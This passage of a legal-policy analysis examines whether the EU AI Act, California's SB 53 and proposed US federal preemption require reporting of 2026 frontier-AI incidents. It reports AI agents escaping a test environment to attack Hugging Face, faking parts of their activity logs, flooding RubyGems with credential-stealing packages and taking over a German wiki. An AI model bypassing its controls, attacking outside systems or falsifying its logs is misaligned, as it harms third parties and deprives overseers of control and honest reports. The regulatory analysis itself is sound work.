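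- Article 2(1)(c) covers companies outside the EU if someone uses their system's output inside it. A laboratory in California could run a research agent at home and still fall under the Act by sending the results to colleagues in Europe.

These routes cover systems, but the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies to models. Pistillo connects the two through recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, permissions and an interface before it can write code or run experiments, and these make it part of a system. By this argument, a developer that gives its staff a working agent has placed the underlying model on the market, even if no outsider can buy it. Pistillo adds that the literal reading would be perverse, because the Act would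 cover a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not its most capable models.

The same recital also contains a good argument against him. It says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exclusion would be unnecessary if the duties never covered internal use. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

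The European Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as placing on the market, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. To count, the use must be essential for providing a product or service to others, or affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a company's public chatbot would probably qualify. A prototype that is only being tested probably wouldn't, unless it affected people's rights, for example by getting into a database of Europeans' personal data.

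Developers might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company specifically develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A company that uses AI to improve AI could claim that it is doing scientific research. Pistillo answers that recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately. The Act defines neither kind, so he borrows definitions from EU chemicals law, which limits scientific research to work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year and counts scaling up a production process as product-oriented research. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw in order to study the flaw would be scientific, but using an agent to make better use of the company's chips would be product-oriented.

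Pistillo admits that the analogy is imperfect. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, does science on a huge scale, and a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in a later model. Still, "specifically" and "sole" are narrow words, and a frontier developer will rarely train its most capable model for science alone.

His reading helps less with the incidents of 2026 than it seems to, because he accepts that Article 2(8) exempts testing before any deployment, including internal deployment. The Act would therefore cover a developer's internal coding agent, but not a prototype still in evaluation, unless staff were also using it for their work.

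### Duties from the start of training

Another reading covers testing, but only for models that a company later releases. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission says the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) also reports that the Commission dates a model's lifecycle from that run. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, mention a way to reconcile this with Article 2, in which the duties bind a developer throughout development if it intends to release the model in the EU, but the Commission can't enforce them until the release.

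Suppose a developer begins training a model in April, skips every test, and releases the model in Europe in October. The Commission could do nothing in April. In October it could ask for the results of the tests that the developer should have run in the spring, and fine the developer for not having them. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations. This supports the view that their duties apply during training, because they will often know this before training ends.

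The three readings lead to different results:

| What the company does | Literal reading | Pistillo's reading | Compliance from the start of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests a model, but never uses or releases it | No duties for the model | No duties for the model | No duties for the model |
| Gives staff in the EU an agent built on a model it never releases | No duties for the model | Duties from first internal use | No duties for the model, unless internal use counts as placing on the market |
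| Trains and tests a model, then releases it in the EU | Duties from release | Duties from first internal use or release | Duties from the start of training, enforceable at release |

None of them covers a model that a company only tests, even if that model is its most dangerous. A developer could also keep its best model in-house, or release it everywhere except the EU, and enforcement might never be triggered.

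In October 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, in what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first enforcement test of the rules. That month, a Commission official interpreted the rules differently, saying that the Commission would not apply them during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, expects this broad interpretation to lead to legal disputes with the companies.

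The official's position would let the Commission act on the known cases, but the Act's text gives it little support. Nothing in Article 2 makes the Act apply when a model escapes. The nearest provision, Article 2(1)(c), concerns the output of AI systems, not models, and requires someone in the EU to use that output, not merely be harmed by it. If the Act applies only after an escape, the developer also had no duty under it to secure the test environment beforehand. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and which OpenAI released on 9 July, the Commission would do better to argue that the duties applied from the start of training.

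Experts whom Soares interviewed disagreed about how far the AI Office's powers go. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing and resources. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on how those powers apply to models still in testing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested holding companies to the Code of Practice and making clear that regulators could require measures such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem.

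### The definition of an incident in the American state laws

California's SB 53 has fewer problems with scope, because it applies from the start of training and expressly covers internal use. Whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face depended instead on the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The New York and Illinois laws that take effect in 2027 use the same definition.

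Three of the definition's four categories (stolen or compromised weights, catastrophic harm, and loss of control) require actual harm, so they do not apply. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but nobody was killed or injured.

The remaining category, deception, has three elements, which Arnold and Llerena examined in July.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, because the agents had bypassed their restrictions but public reports didn't yet show whether they had tried to hide it. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the later investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding makes deception much easier to prove.

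The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack probably meets this condition, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment.

Finally, the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the hardest element to meet. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the financial harm was limited and nobody was physically injured, so the incident was far less severe than the disasters the law describes. Hundreds of agents attacking a real company together could well be an early sign of such a disaster, but a developer could reasonably disagree.

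For SB 53 to cover an incident, the model involved must also have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI's prototype passed that threshold.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. State senator Scott Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws also wouldn't cover another incident, the takeover of the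 German wiki.

### "Serious harm to property" in the EU

In the EU, the duty to report depends on the definition of a serious incident, which legislators wrote for AI systems and did not adapt when they added the chapter on models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
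- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Bastians and Herbosch applied this list to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack caused no death or harm to health, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. The remaining category is harm to property, but at least for AI systems, "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the attack didn't damage any. So the definition, read literally, excludes the attack.

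The Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines state that serious incidents also include serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, such as cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. The Code of Practice has a similar rule. Bastians and Herbosch argue that breaches "related to the model" include attacks by the model as well as attacks on it, because a model that exfiltrates itself is the attacker, and because the code lists cyberattacks by models among the risks that companies must address.

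They find the Commission's reading compelling because incident reports exist to tell the regulator about systemic risks, and the EU's Court of Justice interprets laws in light of their purpose. That is a good argument for expecting companies to report, but a less secure basis for a fine, because neither the guidelines nor the code is binding and a company could argue that the Commission has added a fifth result to a list of four.

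The duty also depends on which models took part. Bastians and Herbosch argue that GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement brought the attack within the Act, since a model need only have led to the incident indirectly. In their view, OpenAI then had to include the prototype in its report, because the prototype was the main attacker and omitting it would have left out the most relevant information. They accept that the prototype could not have triggered the duty alone. Whether Sol triggered it is also open to dispute, because OpenAI released Sol after the incident had begun, though before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

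OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. Commission officials said both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a report on a May incident involving RubyGems, a public registry of software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI's agents had flooded the registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, according to Bastians and Herbosch. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

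Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the takeover of the German wiki. Asked about the takeover in early September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took him to mean a report on the wiki, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the takeover. Regnier, as quoted, didn't specify which incident the report covered, so he may have meant the one on Hugging Face. As TNW points out, the code has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without causing measurable harm.

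### Executive Order N-9-26 and the proposed amendments

California has started to revise its definition. Executive Order N-9-26 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to consult the Office of Emergency Services and recommend changes to the law. The new definition is meant to cover loss-of-control incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. In response, the legal think tank LawAI drafted *Recommended Amendments to California’s AI Incident Reporting Provisions*.

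Its main proposal would make four kinds of event reportable even if no one is harmed: theft of, or unauthorised access or changes to, an unreleased model's weights; a model getting around its developer's controls; an autonomous cyberattack by a model; and damage to critical infrastructure. A developer can observe these events, but can't say with confidence whether an incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so they couldn't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. The Office of Emergency Services could add categories without a new statute.

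Another amendment would require a company that qualifies as a frontier developer to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including internal models and those still in training. Without this change, as training becomes more efficient, models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may surpass today's frontier models while remaining exempt.

LawAI also wants better reports. A developer reporting an incident now has to give only its date, a brief description, the reason it is reportable, and whether the model was in internal use. Large developers also send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, but they choose which assessments to make, so a company can limit what it discloses by investigating less. LawAI would replace the summaries with quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk, and would require an update within 24 hours if a risk rose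 substantially above the level last reported.

The broader definition could produce many reports. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in its search for incidents. If a model had got around some control in 1% of them, the company would have had about 1,400 events to report, most of them probably trivial. Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the burden, such as periodic reports for less urgent events and a brief initial notice for serious ones, with details later. California could also set a threshold, requiring an immediate report when a model reaches an outside system and a quarterly count of failed or contained attempts.

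Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. Bastians and Herbosch propose that the EU consider protecting companies from sanctions if they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. Under a softer version, the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

### A ruling, new guidelines or a different statute

The EU's courts could give a binding answer on the AI Act's scope, but only if a suitable case reaches them, perhaps because a company challenges a fine. The attack on Hugging Face may not provide one, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part and judges could therefore decide the case without ruling on whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company.

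The Commission could revise its guidelines much sooner. It could confirm that a serious cybersecurity breach includes an attack by a model, say whether near misses count, and explain which internal uses are essential to a company's products. Companies would then know what the Commission expects, but a court could still disagree. Guidelines also can't add a trigger that Article 2 lacks.

A statute could settle the question by placing the duties on any company that trains models above a set amount of computing power, whether or not it releases them. California already defines frontier developers this way, so it mainly needs a better definition of an incident. The EU would have to amend the Act. Bastians and Herbosch suggest extending the reporting duty to internal models that could foreseeably have a substantial impact in the EU, although they doubt the present text allows this. The amendment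 should also cover models in testing, because the prototype that attacked Hugging Face was being tested at the time. OpenAI would then have to report such an attack whether or not a model it had released also took part.

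## What the European Union has the power to require

To cover a model that never leaves its developer, the EU would have to amend the AI Act, which it can do only if its treaties give it the power. The treaties don't mention AI. Legislators based the Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws (replace differing national rules with common ones) to improve the single market. The July 2026 amendments rest on the same article, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

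Article 114 isn't limited to any one subject. Marušić notes in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that this makes it flexible but also allows what the legal scholar Stephen Weatherill calls "competence creep", in which the EU gradually takes over matters that the treaties left to member states. Most of the limits on the article come from court cases about tobacco.

### The Court's test

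In 1998 the EU banned almost all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products. Germany sued, and in October 2000 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the ban in a case known as Tobacco Advertising. The Court held that Article 114, then numbered differently, does not give the EU a general power to regulate the market. The EU can use it only if differences between national laws obstruct trade or appreciably distort competition, or are likely to, and only if the EU's law helps to remove or prevent that problem.

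A ban on tobacco adverts in magazines could have met this test, because magazines cross borders and countries with strict advertising laws would probably have started to keep foreign ones out. But the directive also banned adverts on café ashtrays and parasols, which did nothing to help trade in those products. Nor did it guarantee that companies could sell a compliant product in every member state.

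Germany had argued that the directive was really about public health. The Court accepted that health can be a decisive reason for a law, as long as the law also improves the market. The same principle helps the AI Act, whose supporters openly want to make AI safe.

Later cases went better for the legislature. In 2007 the EU capped the price of mobile phone calls made abroad, and Vodafone and three other operators challenged the cap. *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2010) explains that the EU could act because member states were under pressure to lower prices and would probably have adopted different measures. In Philip Morris (2016), the Court upheld a directive that banned menthol cigarettes and standardised health warnings. The Court confirmed that a law based on Article 114 may set conditions for selling a product or ban it outright. The EU could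 therefore probably require approval before a company releases a model, as it does for many medicines.

### From hiring software to a training run

Article 114 is a firm basis for certifying high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. If Spain required one test for discrimination and Germany another, the maker might have to build and certify two versions. A single conformity assessment removes that obstacle. According to Recital 3 of the Act, some member states had already explored their own rules, and Marušić points out that, under the Court's case law, the EU needn't name them. Under Recital 1, member states may not restrict AI systems unless the Act allows it, and the tobacco directive lacked such a guarantee.

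The Council's lawyers also supported Article 114 as the legal basis in September 2022, before legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models. Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis "is not justified"* reports that the lawyers considered it the only appropriate basis for the high-risk rules. They accepted Article 16, on data protection, as a further basis for limits on processing biometric data.

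Marušić is less sure that Article 114 can support the Act's protection of fundamental rights. It would be the wrong legal basis if protecting those rights were the Act's main aim and the market were secondary. This objection is weak for hiring software, because companies sell it across borders, even if the reason for regulating it is to prevent discrimination.

A duty to evaluate models before sale also has a good legal basis. Companies offer the same model throughout the EU, and a member state that required its own tests for biological or cyber risks could delay the model's release there. Italy saw a similar disruption in March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks, but the authority was applying EU data law. Defenders of the testing duty would struggle to name a member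 state that was about to require tests for dangerous capabilities when the Act became law in 2024, so they would have to argue, as in Vodafone, that public pressure made such laws likely.

The same basis probably covers tests during training if the developer later sells the model. The results help the regulator judge whether the product is safe, and product law often regulates how companies make things as well as what they sell.

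The legal basis is much weaker if training never leads to a product. Suppose the EU forbade anyone to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without isolating its test systems from the internet. A model that stays in the laboratory doesn't cross a border, so applying the rule to it would do as little for trade as the ban on advertising on ashtrays.

Supporters of such a rule could rely on another part of the Tobacco Advertising judgment, in which the Court accepted that a law may include provisions that don't help trade if they are necessary to stop companies from evading the ones that do. A developer might keep its most capable model in-house and sell only a smaller one trained using it. A duty covering both models would stop the developer from avoiding the rules by keeping the dangerous work separate from the product.

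The other argument is about competition. The Court of Justice thought the advantages that advertising agencies gained from lax tobacco laws were too remote to count. It contrasted them with differences in production costs, which had prompted an EU law on titanium dioxide, a white pigment. That law regulated waste from the factories rather than the safety of the pigment. Suppose Germany required €100 million of security and inspections for a €1 billion training run, and Ireland required none. A developer in Germany would pay 10% more than an Irish competitor for the same run.

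Marušić doubts that the competition argument applies to the AI Act, because member states had only explored national rules. That seems too strict, since in Vodafone the Court accepted that laws that member states had not yet adopted could justify EU action. Supporters would still need evidence that member states were likely to regulate training in different ways.

Neither argument would cover a research institute that trained a dangerous model and sold nothing, so the EU might need another power to regulate one. When it regulated genetically modified organisms in 1990, it used its single market power for their release and sale, but its environmental power for laboratory work with modified microorganisms. A law on AI training could follow that example only if it was mainly about environmental harm. Article 352 of the treaty lets the EU act when no other article gives it the power it needs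 to reach a treaty objective, but every government has to agree.

The present Act mostly avoids these difficulties because of the triggers in Article 2. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the July amendments left those triggers in place.

### Security, proportionality and subsidiarity

National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. During the negotiations, legislators clarified that the Act doesn't affect member states' security powers or apply to military and defence uses, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). The Act doesn't apply to a system that France's defence ministry orders solely to choose military targets, however dangerous the system is. But if the developer also sells it to airports, the Act applies to that civilian use. A company isn't exempt merely because its product could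 threaten national security. The EU can make a company test whether its commercial chatbot would help with biological weapons, because that duty concerns the company's product and not a government's security operations.

The principle of proportionality forbids the EU from going further than its aim requires. In Vodafone, the Court of Justice upheld a cap on roaming charges, noting that the average roaming call had cost €1.15 a minute, more than five times the cost of providing the wholesale service. The Commission had studied the alternatives thoroughly, and the cap was temporary. A duty to evaluate models or isolate test systems would probably pass this review, but to ban all training above a threshold, the EU would need evidence that evaluation and isolation weren't enough.

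The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has weaker supporting evidence than the roaming cap had. The Commission published its impact assessment for the Act in 2021, before anyone had drafted that chapter. The chapter could still survive a legal challenge, because the Court lets legislators rely on other information. In technical fields, the Court usually intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

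Subsidiarity is easier to satisfy. The EU may act only if member states can't achieve the aim well enough alone. A company that releases a model in Ireland can offer it in Poland the same day, so Polish safety rules would depend heavily on what Ireland required.

### Requiring member states to create a crime

The AI Act relies on administrative fines. The Commission can impose them on providers of general-purpose models. Member states set the penalties for most other breaches, and the Act doesn't require them to include prison terms for executives.

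The EU would normally have to use Article 83(2) to require member states to create criminal offences. That article allows only directives, which member states have to write into their own law, and the directives can set only minimum rules on offences and penalties. The EU must already have harmonised the area, and common criminal law must be essential to making its policy work. A government can suspend the negotiations if it thinks a draft would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system.

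The Environmental Crime Directive (2024/1203) shows what this route can achieve. It lists 20 offences, such as illegal dumping of waste, that member states must punish when committed intentionally. Many are also crimes when committed through serious negligence. For some intentional offences that cause a death, the maximum sentence must be at least ten years in prison. For the more serious offences by companies, the maximum fine must be at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million. The process was slow. The Commission proposed the directive in December 2021, and member states had until May 2026 to put it into national law.

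An AI directive could similarly make it a crime to give the AI Office false test results, or to release a model without the required evaluation if someone then died. The Commission would have to show that criminal law was essential. For environmental crime, it was able to cite years of weak enforcement under an earlier directive. It has no comparable record for general-purpose models, because its power to fine their providers is only four months old.

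Article 83(2) also wouldn't help much with models that stay inside the company. If the AI Act doesn't cover their training, the EU hasn't harmonised that area and can't use Article 83(2) to create offences there. Article 83(1) might be more useful after the break-ins of 2026, because it allows minimum rules on certain serious cross-border crimes, including computer crime. A 2013 directive already requires member states to punish intentional illegal access to computer systems. The EU could try to extend it to people who recklessly run an AI agent that breaks into such a system.

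### Rules that member states can no longer add

When the EU fully harmonises a matter, member states can no longer set stricter rules on it. In Philip Morris, the Court of Justice held that letting member states replace harmonised packaging rules with their own would undermine the directive. Article 114 allows exceptions, but a member state that wants a new, stricter rule must have new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the workplace, and a problem specific to that state. The Commission then decides whether to allow the rule. A national law against AI-assisted bioweapons or loss of control would rarely qualify.

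*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* (2026), an article in the Common Market Law Review, argues that the Act's main effect is probably to displace national law. The Act covers almost all AI systems but imposes substantive duties on only a fraction of them. On this argument, member states mostly can't impose their own AI rules on the rest. The article argues that the debate should recognise that preventing 27 different sets of rules was a central purpose of the Act, though it doesn't object to harmonisation.

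Italy's AI law of 2025 supports this argument. Under Article 3, the law adds no duties for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the EU's Act. But Italy created a crime of spreading harmful deepfakes, punishable by up to five years in prison.

Member states therefore keep some powers, including most of their criminal and negligence law and control over military and national security uses of AI. The Act lets them adopt stricter rules on some police uses of face recognition, and rules on AI at work that are more favourable to employees. Under Article 82, national authorities can act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people.

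The argument that the AI Act displaces national law is weaker for models that never leave the laboratory. In Philip Morris, the Court let member states regulate the aspects of packaging that the directive did not regulate. If the AI Act doesn't cover training that never leads to a product, a member state such as France could claim the right to make developers isolate their test systems. A developer could answer that legislators exempted research deliberately, to protect innovation and scientific freedom, and that France was undoing their choice. The Act doesn't clearly settle the point. If France won, member states could regulate the training that the EU has the least secure basis to regulate under Article 114.

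### What a court challenge would have to decide

Governments had a little over two months after the Act's publication in July 2024 to challenge it directly. A company can still challenge it indirectly. If the Commission fined OpenAI, for example, OpenAI could ask the EU courts to annul the fine because the duty it enforced was invalid. A company can also sue in a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. The tobacco companies in Philip Morris did this in London before Britain had put the directive into national law.

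*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identified two cases that invoke the Act, but both concern Article 86, on the right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI. Hungary's challenge to the European Media Freedom Act is more relevant because it disputes the use of Article 114 as a legal basis. Hungary argues that the law doesn't govern the economic side of media services, according to the Court of Justice's notice of the case. The case was still pending in January 2026 (Civil Liberties Union for Europe, 2026). A Hungarian victory would encourage challenges to the AI Act, though the AI Act would be easier to defend, because it is easier to show that a commercial AI model is a product than that a rule on editorial independence helps trade.

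Judges hearing a challenge to the duties for general-purpose models would have to decide whether conflicting national rules were likely in 2024 and whether the duties help companies sell models across borders. If not, they would also have to decide how much of the Act to annul. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down the whole tobacco directive because keeping the lawful parts would have meant rewriting it. The chapter on general-purpose models is easier to separate from the rest of the Act, so the rules for high-risk systems would probably survive.

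When a provision has more than one possible meaning, the Court prefers the one that is consistent with the treaties. Under Pistillo's reading, a company can place a model on the market by using it internally, and opponents could object that Article 114 doesn't authorize rules that broad. The Court could avoid the problem by adopting the literal reading and leaving the Act in force. People who want the Act to cover models before release are more likely to lose this way than through annulment.

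## What American states, Congress and federal agencies have the power to require

American states have a general power, which lawyers call the police power, to legislate for the health and safety of their residents, so California could pass SB 53 without showing that the law would help trade. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, but one of these, the power to regulate commerce between the states, easily covers companies that sell AI models nationwide. Federal agencies can require only what a statute allows.

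A state safety law can still fail if it violates the Constitution, for example by restricting speech, or if a valid federal law displaces it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, in which a federal law states what it displaces, from implied preemption. Courts find implied preemption if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or if Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for state law.

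Congress hasn't passed a law that displaces state AI safety laws, though its members and the White House have tried several ways to displace them since 2025.

### Who should regulate model development

The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update. A developer can't train a separate frontier model for each state, so the strictest large state may in practice set the rule for the whole country, including people who can't vote there.

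Matt Schruers, the head of the trade group CCIA, made a more practical argument at a debate on 1 December, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He pointed to online safety laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He also warned that states could define AI products differently, and that small businesses might leave states where compliance was too hard. These are real problems for AI law in general, but they matter less for the three states' frontier laws, which share most of their definitions and put their main duties on the largest developers.

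Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" in the same debate. His bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The White House told Utah's Senate leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia said in the debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI," and he was one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter in June against a three-year freeze on state laws.

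Fiefia nevertheless thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Fiefia thus accepts much of the White House's argument about frontier models. The remaining dispute is about what Congress should offer in exchange for displacing state laws. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave any direct conflicts to the courts. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft of the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it preempts state law so broadly.

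The draft's sponsors replied that states would keep a role, because state attorneys general could receive the companies' confidential reports and enforce the federal rules alongside the US attorney general. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) compared this arrangement with the Clean Air Act. The arrangement would protect the public if federal officials lost interest in enforcement, but it wouldn't let a state respond to a danger that the federal rules had missed.

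Federal law is the better place for a catastrophic-risk standard, because AI systems and the dangers they pose cross state lines. But this is a reason to pass a federal standard, not to remove state laws before one exists.

### Executive Order 14365

The most direct attempt to displace state laws was a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. Congress had the power to enact it, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt, attached to that year's defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

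President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order instructs federal officials and can't repeal a state's law. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives them several tasks:

- The attorney general must create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
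- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and make the states on it ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allows.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive practices displaces state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

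The task force can sue only on a legal ground that existed before the order, such as a constitutional right or a federal statute, and not merely because a law conflicts with the president's policy.

Withholding money, by contrast, leaves the state's law in force, and the state decides whether it can afford to keep it. The order also directs agencies to consider giving other grants only to states that agree not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money. Congress can attach conditions like these to federal funds, but officials can add their own only if the statute behind the grant allows it. A state that lost money could challenge the decision in court.

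Even an unlawful threat may work for a while, because a legislature considering a safety bill has to weigh the possible loss of money and the cost of a lawsuit, even if it expects to win.

### The suits over Colorado's AI Act

The order names only one state law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which was mainly about discrimination. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, which was due to take effect on 30 June. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued that the law violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, xAI also said that it would have to redesign or retrain its Grok model to comply, and that the law applied to any system affecting even one Colorado resident.

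The Justice Department moved to join the case later that month, but argued only that the law violated equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

No court ruled on these arguments. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes as a narrower law about consequential automated decisions. EPIC complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. The suits may have sped up the change, but Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it.

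The outcome in Colorado is therefore a political success for the task force, but it sets no precedent. The Justice Department's argument would also be hard to reuse against SB 53, which doesn't require developers to adjust how a model treats different groups. xAI's arguments about speech and interstate commerce are a more serious threat to frontier laws.

### The FTC's proposed statement

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had replaced its law before the vote. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

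A policy statement, like the European Commission's guidelines, doesn't bind courts. To use this one against a state, the Justice Department or a company would have to persuade a judge that the state's law conflicts with the federal ban on deception. A state law might, for example, require the provider of hiring software to correct it if the software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. The provider can make the correction and describe it accurately to customers. This deceives no one, so the federal ban doesn't seem to displace the state law.

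The argument has even less to do with frontier safety, because SB 53 doesn't require changes to any truthful answer.

### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

A federal statute could override state AI laws, which the order and the FTC can't do. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would forbid states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

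The word "new" could cause a dispute, because California might argue that a duty in force since January 2026 isn't new. The clause also stops states from *enforcing* such laws, which suggests that it covers existing ones, and the sponsors plainly meant it to, but a summary isn't part of the statute. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting the word.

The U.S. House text leaves states free to enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. Florida could probably continue its consumer-law case against OpenAI, because the state's statute applies to all businesses. States could also protect minors, regulate the companies and people who use AI, and set conditions for the AI they buy.

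The definition of auditing also includes any requirement to obtain certification or "other approval" before training or releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. California therefore could not create its own licensing system for frontier models. It could perhaps still order developers to isolate their test systems from the internet, since that is not a disclosure, an audit or a report. But if a state inspector checked the isolation, a developer would object that the inspection was a forbidden outside assessment. The clause would therefore displace the states' mildest laws while arguably leaving them free to pass stricter ones, though compliance with those would be difficult to check.

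Timing is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill would displace state law immediately, while the federal market for private verifiers would take years to set up (Americans for Responsible Innovation). The bill's deadlines support this objection. If it became law on 1 March 2027, California would lose the power to enforce its framework duty that day, but developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a federal framework. Section 9 also has no end date, whereas the June draft would have displaced state laws for three years.

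### A ceiling or a floor

Brad Carson, the group's president, said the June draft would turn a floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling" (Roll Call, 2026). On 19 November Representative Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would instead use "floor preemption", overriding state laws weaker than the federal one but keeping more protective ones in force. The full text isn't public, and the bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

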